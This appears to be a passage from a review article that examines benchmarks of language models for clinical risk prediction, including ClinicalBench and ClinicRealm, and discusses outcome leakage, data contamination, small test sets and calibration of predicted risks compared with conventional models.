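A language model that has learned about lactate and pneumonia from text has some basis for ranking patients by risk. Researchers usually measure the quality of the ranking with a retrospective benchmark. They take records of patients with known outcomes, hide the outcomes, ask the models for predictions and calculate the AUROC. These tests are cheap to run, and other teams can repeat them on shared data such as MIMIC. They are also easy to get wrong, because the record of a finished hospital stay contains many clues about how it ended.

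### Small models and billing codes

*ClinicalBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an early large comparison, came out as a preprint in November 2024 and at a conference in August 2026. It tested 22 language models and 11 conventional models on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death during the hospital stay, length of stay (under one week, one to two weeks, or longer) and readmission. The study used only each adult's first visit and excluded patients with missing values. The models received age, sex and the codes for the visit's diagnoses, procedures and drugs, but no vital signs or laboratory values. The language models received the codes translated into words.

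The table below gives AUROCs on MIMIC-III. The last column gives the range for 15 untrained language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights.

| | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.960 | 0.946 | 0.761–0.873 |
| Length of stay | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.409–0.848 |
| Readmission | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.395–0.498 |

Med42-8B, a version of Llama3-8B that its developers trained further on medical text, predicted death less well than the original, with an AUROC of 0.826 against 0.854. Every language model did worse than guessing at predicting readmission, much as in Wang and colleagues' results, perhaps again because patients who die can't be readmitted.

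Chen and colleagues also report F1 scores, and some are very low. Meditron-7B, a medical model, had an F1 of 20.9% for death, exactly what one gets by predicting that every patient will die. It apparently predicted death for nearly everyone, but its underlying scores still ranked patients moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.773. The low F1 partly reflects a bad cut-off, which a hospital with some labelled patients could adjust.

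Chen and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet beat conventional ones. That is clearly right for the small models, but for the larger ones it depends on the dataset. On MIMIC-III, Meditron-70B's F1 for predicting death was 43.2%, far below XGBoost's 64.5%. On MIMIC-IV it was 47.9%, close to XGBoost's 48.2% and slightly above the 46.3% of a support vector machine, another conventional method. The benchmark also excludes closed models such as GPT-4 because of MIMIC's terms of use, and its open models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is best read as a record of what small open models could do at that time.

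### Larger models against ten training patients

In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with stronger models. They tested 15 language models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, and 11 conventional methods: four tree-based methods and seven neural networks, some of which, such as AdaCare, were designed for sequences of hospital measurements. They ran the language models in April and September 2025.

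The structured data came from the TJH and MIMIC-IV datasets. TJH contains 73 laboratory tests and vital signs for 485 covid-19 patients from the first wave at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. The researchers took 17 variables from MIMIC-IV, including blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen saturation, glucose and the components of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores how conscious a patient is. They trained the conventional models twice, once on the full training set (8,750 patients for MIMIC-IV) and once on ten patients, five with the outcome and five without. The small training set represents a hospital facing a rare or new disease with very few labelled cases. Each test set had 200 patients.

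In predicting mortality on MIMIC-IV, fully trained AdaCare had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.813 for GPT-5. GPT-4o, an older model, reached 0.860 with its best prompt. AdaCare trained on only ten patients had 0.800, the highest of any model trained on that few. Zhu and colleagues conclude from these results that language models often outperform conventional models when data are scarce.

The Tongji data do not support that conclusion. CatBoost, trained on ten patients, had an AUROC of 0.994 there, which left almost no room for a language model to do better. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.968 on the Tongji patients with the simpler of its two prompts. The full results table and the prompts are in Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024), the preprint of *ClinicRealm*, which the researchers later revised.

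Some of the preprint's results for conventional models also look doubtful. Fully trained XGBoost had an AUROC of only 0.646 for MIMIC-IV mortality, and CatBoost had 0.712. A decision tree did worse with 8,750 training patients (0.518) than with ten (0.595). Yet a plain recurrent neural network had 0.918 on the same task, and in ClinicalBench XGBoost had 0.960 on MIMIC-III. Gradient-boosted trees don't normally do this badly on hospital data. The form of their input data probably held them back, so GPT-4o's lead over fully trained XGBoost is weak evidence about boosted trees in general.

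GPT-4o's lead over the models trained on ten patients also depends on the metric. Its AUPRC was 0.42, below the 0.55 of AdaCare trained on ten patients and the 0.82 of fully trained AdaCare. Random guessing would give 0.085, because 17 of the 200 patients died.

Readmission was harder to predict. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.657 using the structured data, compared with 0.825 for the best fully trained network. In the preprint, DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.739, higher than both GPT-5 and the best model trained on ten patients (0.703).

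### The example in the "zero-shot" prompt

Zhu and colleagues call GPT-4o's 0.860 a zero-shot result, but they describe its prompt in the same article as using in-context learning. The prompt text in the preprint largely resolves this apparent contradiction.

The prompt lists each variable with its unit and normal range. It also contains one worked example, a 52-year-old woman who opens her eyes spontaneously and obeys commands at four time points. The example continues with a short analysis, which assumes that vital signs "not shown" are unremarkable, and an answer of 0.3. Somebody wrote that risk, presumably to demonstrate the format, and the prompt omits whether she lived or died. The result is therefore strictly zero-shot, because the prompt contains no labelled patient.

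But this result depended on the example. With the same formatting and no example, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.762, below AdaCare's 0.800 from ten patients. It's not clear why one invented answer would raise the AUROC by ten points. It may have shown the model that an alert patient should get a lower score, which would spread out the predictions. With only 17 deaths in the test set, chance may also have contributed.

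The longer prompt lowered AUROC on the Tongji data, from 0.968 to 0.957 for GPT-4o and from 0.906 to 0.856 for DeepSeek-R1. One possible cause is a wrong unit. The prompt gives albumin, a blood protein, in g/dL with a normal range of 3.5 to 5.5, but the sample patient's values are 34.9, 34.0 and 38.4, which are clearly in g/L. Read as g/dL, they are six to seven times the upper limit. The error can't affect CatBoost, which isn't given the unit.

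Another mismatch affects the length-of-stay results. The task was to predict how many more days a patient would stay, but the prompt defines length of stay as the time from admission to discharge. GPT-4o's predictions for the Tongji patients were off by 14.6 days on average with the simple prompt and 17.9 with the longer one, although the average stay was about 7 days. Several models trained on ten patients were off by about 4 days. The mismatched definition can explain only part of an error that large. An untrained language model also has no data on how long this hospital kept its covid-19 patients in early 2020, while ten local patients give at least a rough idea.

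### Predicting what has already happened

ClinicRealm's most impressive results come from free text. Given the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of a hospital stay, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.979 for identifying patients who died, and GPT-5 reached 0.976. The doctor wrote the summary after the patient had died or gone home, so these results are not forecasts. Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "expired" and "deceased", but the remaining text can still reveal the outcome. It may describe a decision to stop treatment, or lack the medication list and follow-up appointments that a patient going home would have. The sample answer in the prompt mentions a transfer to palliative care and gives a risk of 0.90.

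The journal article acknowledges this leak and describes the task as document classification, which might help with automated coding. The preprint presented the same kind of result simply as mortality prediction.

To test a real forecast, the researchers used only notes from the first 24 hours in MIMIC-III. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 had 0.898, compared with 0.880 for GatorTron, an older kind of language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. The untrained models still did well, but their scores were no longer near-perfect.

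The structured mortality figures have the same flaw, though less obviously. The models received data from the entire stay. For stays longer than seven days, the researchers kept the last seven days in detail and merged everything earlier into one time step. A dying patient's final measurements often show falling blood pressure and no response to speech. GPT-5's 0.813 and AdaCare's 0.943 therefore measure how well each model identifies a patient who is dying or has just died. A doctor who wants a warning on the first day would not have these late measurements.

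ClinicalBench's inputs also include information that would not be available when a prediction is needed. Hospitals assign most billing codes after discharge, so the codes may record events from late in the stay, such as a cardiac arrest on day nine. A long list of procedures also suggests a long stay, which probably explains some of XGBoost's AUROC of 0.938 for length of stay.

A leak helps conventional and language models to different degrees. A conventional model can learn from thousands of patients which late measurements go with death, whereas a language model has to recognise them from general knowledge, which is easy in a letter and harder in a list of numbers. Results from leaky data may therefore misstate the gap between the two kinds of model as well as each one's performance.

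Readmission can legitimately be predicted at discharge, and o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had an AUROC of 0.876 for it using the discharge summaries. However, the 200 test patients include the 17 who died in hospital. They could not be readmitted, but each must still have been labelled as readmitted or not. The researchers count death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. If they also applied that rule to these 17 patients, almost a third of the 53 "readmissions" were deaths that had already happened.

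### Forecasts from earlier data

Two other studies define the prediction time more clearly. In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained their own system on patient records and tested two untrained language models for comparison. They used data from 128,350 MIMIC-IV patients and kept a fifth of the patients for testing. To predict death in hospital or a stay of more than seven days, the models received records from only the first 24 hours of an admission. These records averaged about 4,700 tokens, and one patient in ten had more than 14,000. To predict readmission within 30 days, the models received records from the whole admission.

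The other study, *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models* by Markus and Seinen, used a Dutch general practice database of about 2.8 million patients. It predicted the five-year risk of dementia in 30,985 people aged 55 to 85, and of heart failure or stroke in 9,109 people with type 2 diabetes. The models received each patient's age, sex and a list of which of 47 conditions and drugs appeared in their record in the past year. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, stated a risk to two decimal places. The conventional model was LASSO, a form of logistic regression that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero, and was trained on three quarters of the patients.

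The table compares the AUROCs with those of ClinicRealm.

| Study and outcome | Data the models received | Untrained language model | Trained conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: death in hospital | whole stay | 0.813 (GPT-5) | 0.943 (AdaCare) |
| Shin and Kim: death in hospital | first 24 hours | 0.827 (Llama-3.3-70B) | 0.953 (LightGBM) |
| Shin and Kim: stay over 7 days | first 24 hours | 0.639 (Llama-3.3-70B) | 0.862 (LightGBM) |
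| Shin and Kim: readmission | whole stay | 0.527 (Llama-3.3-70B) | 0.776 (LightGBM) |
| Markus and Seinen: dementia | past year | 0.742 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 0.841 (LASSO) |
| Markus and Seinen: heart failure or stroke | past year | 0.684 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 0.779 (LASSO) |

For death, dementia and heart failure or stroke, the language models trail by 0.10 to 0.13. The gap roughly doubles for long stays and readmission. One would expect this if the models get their weights from medical text, because a long stay depends a good deal on how a particular hospital works. The rows are not otherwise comparable, since the patients and variables differ.

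Model size made little difference in Shin and Kim's test. Qwen3-1.7B has about one fortieth as many weights as Llama-3.3-70B, but its AUROC for death was 0.814, just 0.013 lower. Asking the models to reason first reduced the AUROC for death to 0.678 for Llama and 0.549 for Qwen. Part of this drop may come from the scoring if the researchers used token probabilities, which are poor estimates of risk after a model has written out its reasoning.

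Shin and Kim also asked Qwen3-1.7B whether a patient's next sodium or platelet result would be low. The AUROCs were 0.556 for sodium and 0.525 for platelets, little better than guessing. Earlier results in the record should predict the next one well, so a small model evidently has trouble finding and using them in a long list.

The Dutch result is encouraging given how little information the language model had. It ranked people by their risk of dementia with an AUROC of 0.742 without laboratory values, blood pressure or labelled patients. It is unclear how much of this is due to age alone, because dementia becomes much more common between 55 and 85 and the study has no age-only model for comparison. The two models' predictions correlated only moderately (0.53 to 0.55), and the language model repeated a small set of values, as language models tend to do when they state probabilities.

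None of these figures is an upper limit. The newest language models in the table, and in all of ClinicRealm, are GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which came out in August 2025. The two that Shin and Kim chose for their 2026 paper are older. Lee and colleagues, also without labelled patients, reached an AUROC of 0.926 for death with MedJev, which is higher than any untrained result in the table, though on different patients. The table shows that the models of 2024 and 2025 ranked patients usefully on some outcomes, and that a conventional model trained on thousands of local patients ranked them better on all of them.

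### Language models as summary writers

A hospital could also have a language model summarize the record and a trained classifier make the prediction. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on EHRSHOT, the Stanford dataset. The pipeline turns the patient's diagnoses and drugs into text, has Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-14B write a summary aimed at the outcome in question, and feeds the summary to a smaller text model trained on labelled patients. The results are not zero-shot, though they are sometimes cited alongside zero-shot results. The summaries can include a risk score from the language model, but the benchmark evaluates only the trained classifier's predictions.

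The competing method sorts diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and counts how often each occurs in the past year and in all the time before that. LightGBM or TabPFN then predicts from the 776 counts. For each of eight outcomes, the researchers compared the best variant of each approach. At each patient's earliest prediction time, counting had the highest AUROC on five outcomes and the summaries on three. A third approach, Stanford's pretrained model for medical codes, had the highest on none.

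| | Counts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| Hypertension | 0.729 | 0.682 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Readmission | 0.741 | 0.776 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.837 |

The large difference for lupus is uncertain. Only about 100 of the 3,864 patients in the training and test data combined had the diagnosis, and the order reverses on AUPRC (0.118 for counts and 0.093 for summaries). Where the summaries did better, one can't tell how much of the gain came from the language model's medical knowledge and how much from the classifier's training.

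Gao and colleagues repeated the test with each patient's latest prediction time and had to drop readmission because its prevalence had fallen from 8.2% to 0.5%. It fell because a patient's last recorded visit is, almost by definition, not followed by a readmission. Choosing that visit requires knowing the future, and the same mistake would be harder to notice with an outcome whose prevalence changed less.

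### Whether the models have seen the patients

Contamination means that a model's training data includes the test data or text about the test patients. A contaminated model can appear to predict outcomes when it is reproducing them from its training data. This is a real risk with small public tables, such as the breast cancer table that Garnelo and Czarnecki found Claude had memorised.

The Tongji data are an obvious candidate. Anyone can download them from GitHub, and the 2020 paper that introduced them presented a mortality model for the same patients. A language model could have learned from that paper which laboratory tests distinguish survivors from patients who died, without memorising any patient's data. This might partly explain GPT-4o's 0.968. The score might equally reflect an easy task, since CatBoost did better with only ten training patients.

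It is harder to assess whether the models saw MIMIC in training. Researchers need approval to obtain it, so the raw tables should not be on the open web, although excerpts and derived files could be. The curators also replaced the real dates, so the sample patient in ClinicRealm's prompt has a stay in November 2201. In a supplement, Zhu and colleagues compare the release dates of the data with those of the models, but dates can rule out exposure only if a model's training ended before the data came out, and MIMIC-III had been available since 2016.

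The results are evidence against wholesale memorisation. A model that had memorised the outcomes of individual MIMIC patients would be able to predict both readmission and death, but the untrained models in ClinicalBench and in Shin and Kim's test predicted readmission at or below chance. The models may still have had subtler help, such as exposure to many papers about which variables predict death in MIMIC.

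Contamination can also favour the older models used for comparison. GatorTron and two other older language models in ClinicRealm were originally trained on data that included MIMIC-III notes, possibly those of the test patients. The newer models still beat GatorTron on the notes from the first 24 hours.

Testing on private records avoids most of the contamination problem. The Dutch database isn't public, so the AUROCs of 0.742 and 0.684 very probably reflect medical knowledge rather than knowledge of the patients. They don't show how much contamination raises scores elsewhere, because nobody has run the same tasks on a public dataset with the same variables. Another option is to test a model on data published after its training ended, as one experiment on learning from labelled examples did.

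### Answers that never came

XGBoost returns a number for every patient, but a language model may refuse to answer, reach its length limit in the middle of its reasoning, or produce output that a program can't read. ClinicRealm's prompts also allow "don't know" as an answer.

Dropping these patients makes a model look better if it fails on the difficult ones. Zhu and colleagues kept them and assigned a risk of 0.5, which they describe as non-informative. This value isn't entirely neutral for the AUROC, which depends on where 0.5 ranks among the model's other predictions. If a model assigns a risk of 0.2 to most survivors and 0.6 to most patients who die, a patient assigned 0.5 ranks above most survivors. If failures are more common for the sickest patients, whose records are longest, the substitution could raise the AUROC.

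The scoring of unanswered cases matters more when a model often fails to answer. When Shin and Kim tested their own trained system on EHRSHOT, 2.6% of cases ended without an answer. Leaving these cases out gave an average AUROC of 0.771, and scoring them as 0.5 gave 0.767. Some of the small models in ClinicRealm failed far more often, and its results table omits those that strayed too far from the requested format. The published range of scores therefore excludes some of the worst performers.

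### Seventeen deaths and thirty patients

ClinicRealm's MIMIC-IV test set has 17 patients who died and 183 who survived, so the AUROC is calculated from 3,111 pairs, each with one patient from each group. Each patient who died appears in 183 pairs. Moving one of these patients from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom would therefore lower its AUROC by 0.059 (183/3,111), nearly as much as GPT-4o's lead of 0.060 over AdaCare trained on ten patients.

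The researchers' error estimates support the same conclusion. Resampling the test patients gave standard deviations of 0.039 for GPT-4o and 0.063 for AdaCare. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.074, which is larger than the difference itself. Resampling the test patients also doesn't capture the chance involved in choosing ten training patients, and a different ten could have produced a much better or worse AdaCare. The headline finding about scarce data is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but this benchmark was too small to test it.

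Small numbers also weaken the clinicians' review of the models' reasoning. Five clinicians examined 100 cases, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that flawed logic is characteristic of missed outcomes, but there was only one missed outcome. False alarms are better documented, because the models wrongly flagged 60 of the 84 patients who did not have the outcome.

*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (Maliha and Kabir, 2026) has the smallest test set. Its data come from a public table of 1,190 patients and 11 variables, such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. The task was to identify patients who already had coronary artery disease, not to predict who would develop it. A language model rewrote each row as a short clinical report, and GPT and Gemini then classified the reports. For the classification step, the researchers drew 100 patients, half of them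 with the disease, and tested on 30.

Without examples, GPT classified 20 of the 30 test patients correctly (66.7%, 95% Wilson confidence interval 48.8% to 80.8%). Half the patients had the disease, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, and this result alone doesn't rule out guessing. Gemini classified 18 correctly (60.0%, interval 42.3% to 75.4%), but the sample is too small to show which model is better. Estimating an accuracy near 67% to within five percentage points would have required about 340 test patients.

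The random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, had an accuracy of 92.9% (interval 88.9% to 95.5%) on a separate test set of 238 patients. The whole interval lies above GPT's, so the random forest was very likely better, even though the two models were tested on different patients. They also had different information. When Maliha and Kabir had a model extract the values from the written reports again, only 45.3% of the reports matched the original row in every field. In their sample report, a woman with "type 4" chest pain has typical angina, but the fourth type in their own list is "asymptomatic".

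The individual counts are more informative than the accuracy. GPT flagged 23 of the 30 patients as having the disease, including 14 of the 15 who had it and 9 of the 15 who did not.

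## Whether the probabilities of untrained models match outcomes

Most of the retrospective benchmarks measured ranking. Studies that checked the risks themselves usually found large errors, but not always in the same direction.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at two hospitals

In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. One task was to predict whether an inpatient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville would go home within 24 hours. The other was to predict, from MIMIC-IV data, whether a patient in a Boston emergency department would enter intensive care within 24 hours. They drew 1,500 patients at random from each dataset and wrote each patient's row as JSON. In some runs they added five labelled patients to the prompt, choosing similar ones where possible. For comparison,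 they trained CatBoost, a conventional model, on each hospital's own data.

| | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with five examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| CatBoost | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

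CatBoost ranked patients far better on both tasks. Its calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk, lay almost on the diagonal, while the curves of both GPT models were far from it.

The study design somewhat favored CatBoost. Many of the inputs for the discharge task came from the hospital's audit log, which records how staff use patients' charts. Brown and colleagues kept the 15 log measures that were most useful to CatBoost, and medical text probably contains little about how such measures relate to discharge. They also entered missing numbers as −1. A tree can learn that −1 means "missing", but a language model might treat it as a real value.

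The published confidence intervals are also too narrow. For GPT-4's AUROC of 0.602, the interval of 0.592 to 0.612 is implausibly narrow for 1,500 patients and a rare outcome. It appears to measure uncertainty in the average AUROC across 30 random resamples, not in the AUROC itself. If so, the correct interval is about five and a half times as wide (√30), or roughly 0.55 to 0.66. The gap between GPT-4 and CatBoost is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-4 with and without examples could easily be due to chance.

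### A good Brier score from almost random predictions

On the intensive care task, GPT-3.5 ranked patients almost at random, yet its Brier score was much lower than GPT-4's (0.06 versus 0.219, where lower is better). Comparing both scores with that of a constant forecast at the prevalence π, which is π(1 − π), shows why.

The published scores are enough to estimate the prevalence, π. CatBoost was well calibrated and ranked patients well, so it must have beaten the constant forecast. GPT-3.5's predictions had almost no relation to the outcome, so they can't have beaten it. The constant forecast's score is therefore between CatBoost's 0.042 and GPT-3.5's score of about 0.06, which puts the prevalence at roughly 4% to 6%.

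A forecast that ignored the patients' data would thus have matched or beaten GPT-3.5, and its Brier score would have been about a quarter of GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 scored well because it gave most patients a low risk of a rare event. GPT-4 distinguished to some extent between patients who would need intensive care and those who would not, but its score implies that its predicted risks differed from the prevalence by a root mean square of some 40 percentage points. Because the prevalence was near 5%, risks that far from it can only be too high.

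On the discharge task, answering 50% for every patient gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 at any prevalence. GPT-4 scored 0.251, and GPT-3.5 did much worse.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed to these errors. Brown and colleagues asked for a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct, which is not the probability of the event. If a model answers "no" with 95% confidence, the predicted risk is 5%, and recording it as 95% would reverse the prediction. The article describes the output both as a likelihood of correctness and as the probability of the event, so it is unclear how the researchers converted it. GPT-3.5's low Brier score suggests that they did not make this mistake for that model. But even with a correct conversion, a "no" with 70% confidence implies a risk of 30%, six times the prevalence, so modest confidence alone is enough to make a model overestimate rare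 events.

Brown and colleagues also tested the effect of blurring personal details, as a hospital might before sending data to an outside company. They grouped demographic variables such as age and race into four to eight categories, then into two, and finally removed them. CatBoost's AUROC never changed by more than 0.003. GPT-4's AUROC without examples rose slightly in most cases, such as from 0.602 to 0.633 with mild blurring on the Boston data. With examples, it fell from 0.610 to 0.530 when the demographic variables were removed. The researchers conclude that language models are more sensitive to such changes. The fall to 0.530 supports this, but the smaller changes are within the range of chance once the intervals are corrected.

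### Confidence and instruction tuning

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, had already studied calibration on a much larger scale, using US census data rather than patient data. Their main task was to predict, from ten characteristics such as age, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The test set had 160,000 people, so chance barely affects the results. They compared 17 language models, many of them both before and after training to follow instructions (the base and instruction-tuned versions).

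Most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but none was nearly as well calibrated when the researchers used token probabilities. Base models gave nearly everyone a probability around 50%, while tuned models often gave values near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B had an AUROC of 0.86 in both versions, but the base version was underconfident by 0.07 on average, and the tuned version was overconfident by 0.22.

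Asking for a stated probability improved the calibration of most tuned models. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while its AUROC dropped only from 0.85 to 0.83. Llama 3 70B's ECE barely improved, from 0.27 to 0.25. For each of the five census tasks, at least one language model was well calibrated, but which one varied by task, so someone without labelled data would not have known which to choose.

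*Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (2026), a study of clinical prediction from limited data, reports that the language models' raw probabilities for sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia also clustered near 0 and 1.

### The same model on different tables

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) used Cruz and colleagues' software to test models on many subjects besides income. They collected 31 tables, on subjects from taxi rides to mushrooms, and took up to 1,000 rows from each. They had the models predict each table's usual outcome as well as other columns, which made 316 tasks. The four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, answered with a single letter, and the researchers calculated risks from the token probabilities.

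Seven of the tables describe patients. Another five concern health more broadly, for example whether a survey respondent has high blood pressure.

| Table | GPT-4o: AUROC | GPT-4o: ECE | GPT-4o-mini: AUROC | GPT-4o-mini: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, critically ill patients | 0.923 | 0.092 | 0.890 | 0.137 |
| Sepsis within 6 hours, intensive care | 0.657 | 0.126 | 0.594 | 0.027 |
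| Readmission within 30 days, diabetes | 0.494 | 0.130 | 0.498 | 0.096 |
| Grade of brain tumour | 0.899 | 0.143 | 0.884 | 0.243 |
| Malignant breast mass | 0.991 | 0.036 | 0.812 | 0.573 |
| Heart disease | 0.898 | 0.205 | 0.876 | 0.250 |
| Diabetes (Pima dataset) | 0.823 | 0.240 | 0.788 | 0.433 |

GPT-4o-mini's ECE ranges from 0.027 to 0.573, so a model's calibration depends on the task. Its lowest ECE was on sepsis, where its AUROC was poor. If few of these patients developed sepsis, the model could have achieved that ECE by predicting a low risk for everyone. GPT-4o's excellent results on breast masses may partly reflect memorisation, because the breast cancer data are widely available and another model, Claude, had memorised such a dataset. Only the first three rows of the table are forecasts, since the rest concern a condition the patient already has.

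Ren and colleagues found that many calibration curves lay entirely above or entirely below the diagonal, meaning that the model's predicted risks were too low or too high for everyone in that task. This differs from the overconfidence that Cruz and colleagues described, where predictions are too extreme. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models can identify which variables matter but misestimate how common the outcome is.

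That fits the base-rate argument, but the curves don't prove it. If the shift is large enough, a model that also gives the evidence too much weight can have a curve entirely on one side of the diagonal. Only the calibration slope would distinguish it from a model with just a base-rate error.

### Predicting success without labelled data

A hospital that uses an untrained model for lack of labelled patients can't calculate the model's AUROC or ECE, so Ren and colleagues looked for signs of success that don't require labels.

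Asking a model how well it would do was of little use, except to some extent with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four. Testing it on other columns of the same table did not help either. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between tables explained only 19% of the variation in AUROC, and the rest came from differences between outcomes within a table. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that predicts death well will also predict readmission well.

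The spread of a model's predicted risks was the best sign of how well it ranked patients. When a model gave nearly everyone the same risk, it usually ranked them badly. Across the 31 main tasks, the standard deviation of the predicted risks explained 60% of the variation in AUROC for GPT-4o, but only 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini's average AUROC was 0.84 in the tasks where its risks had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 overall.

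This threshold would be misleading for rare outcomes. If risks are calibrated, their standard deviation can't exceed √(π(1 − π)), where π is the outcome's prevalence. At a prevalence of 2.6% the limit is 0.16, so a model that reached the threshold of 0.4 would be miscalibrated. A wide spread is a sign of good ranking, and Ren and colleagues offer no comparable sign of good calibration. A hospital that knows what share of its patients die can at least compare it with the model's average prediction.

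### Calibration of newer models

Three studies from 2026 tested newer models on health data.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, gave three small commercial models the sex and age of 2,186 students at a Chinese university, along with their questionnaire scores for anxiety and other psychological symptoms. The models predicted whether each student would screen positive on a separate depression questionnaire, as 24.4% did. A positive screen is not a diagnosis. The table shows the results for the two prompts without examples, a basic one (A) and one that explained the cut-off (B). The scaled Brier score is calculated from the published Brier score and the prevalence, and a score of 0 corresponds to a constant forecast.

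| | AUROC | Brier | Scaled Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, A | 0.798 | 0.168 | 0.09 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, B | 0.789 | 0.176 | 0.05 | 0.162 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, A | 0.624 | 0.173 | 0.06 | 0.061 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, B | 0.783 | 0.163 | 0.12 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, A | 0.814 | 0.294 | −0.59 | 0.361 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, B | 0.818 | 0.286 | −0.55 | 0.354 |
| Logistic regression | 0.844 | 0.174 | 0.06 | 0.204 |
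| XGBoost | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.30 | 0.045 |

Of the three language models, Gemini was the best at ranking students by risk, but its probabilities were by far the worst calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. Predicting zero risk for every student would have given an ECE of 0.244, so Gemini's error must come at least partly from predicting risks that were too high.

Logistic regression had a higher ECE than either GPT or Claude. The researchers had weighted its training data so that the positive and negative groups of students had equal total weight. The model was therefore fitted to a prevalence of 50%, and its calibration intercept was −1.39. A model trained on local data can still be poorly calibrated if the training method distorts the prevalence.

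Yang and colleagues report intercepts and slopes for language models only when the prompt included labelled examples. With four examples, two of them positive, Gemini had an intercept of −1.21 and a slope of 1.04. In another year group, where 27.9% screened positive, the figures were −0.93 and 1.00. A model that weighted the evidence correctly but used a prevalence of 50% would have intercepts of −1.13 and −0.95. Gemini's intercepts are close to these, which is the best support so far for the base-rate argument. The evenly split examples do not seem to be the cause, because Gemini's ECE was about twice as high without them.

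Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, obtained much better calibration from GPT-5.5 Thinking without giving it any examples. The 201 patients in their main analysis had bled from a burst artery in the brain, and 60 (29.9%) later suffered further brain injury from poor blood flow. The researchers entered severity grades, scan scores, laboratory values and treatments into ChatGPT and asked for the risk of this later injury as a percentage, first using data from day 1, then adding day 3, and finally day 5.

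| Data up to | AUROC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | −0.037 | 0.807 |
| Day 3 | 0.709 | −0.240 | 0.897 |
| Day 5 | 0.747 | −0.348 | 0.969 |

On day 1, the overall level of predicted risk was almost exactly right. By day 5, the model overestimated risk somewhat (95% confidence interval for the calibration intercept −0.677 to −0.019), so a predicted risk of 38% corresponded to an actual risk of about 30%. None of the calibration slopes differed clearly from 1. The Brier scores, between 0.183 and 0.189, were a little better than the 0.209 of a constant forecast.

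The day 5 results probably overstate the model's performance. Sixteen of the 60 patients already showed evidence of the injury by then, so the model was not forecasting their outcomes. Without them, the outcome's prevalence falls to 23.8%. Ay and colleagues recalculated the AUROC for the remaining patients but not the calibration, and the model may well overestimate risk more in this group.

In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction. Of the 175 patients, all with bleeding within the brain, 139 (79.4%) were dead or at least moderately disabled at discharge. GPT-5 received values such as blood pressure and creatinine, along with selected images from the brain scan. Its AUROC of 0.85 equalled that of a conventional model trained on 352 earlier patients, but its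 scaled Brier score was −0.17, compared with 0.23 for the conventional model. A score below zero is worse than a constant forecast, but the interval for GPT-5 runs from −0.58 to 0.10, so it may not really be worse. The older GPT-4.1 scored 0.13.

The risks GPT-5 predicted were too low, and this would have affected decisions. At a threshold of 50%, its net benefit was 0.50, compared with 0.59 for treating everyone, because too many patients who later had poor outcomes fell below the threshold. At 80%, GPT-5 had a higher net benefit than treating everyone (0.16 against −0.03) but a lower one than GPT-4.1 (0.35). GPT-5's AUROC without the images was 0.79, but the calibration results are all for predictions made with them.

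### Too high or too low

Sorting these results by prevalence suggests a pattern.

| Outcome | Prevalence | Model | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (Lee and colleagues) | 2.6% | MedJev | Far too high |
| Intensive care within 24 hours (Brown and colleagues) | about 5% | GPT-4 | Far too high |
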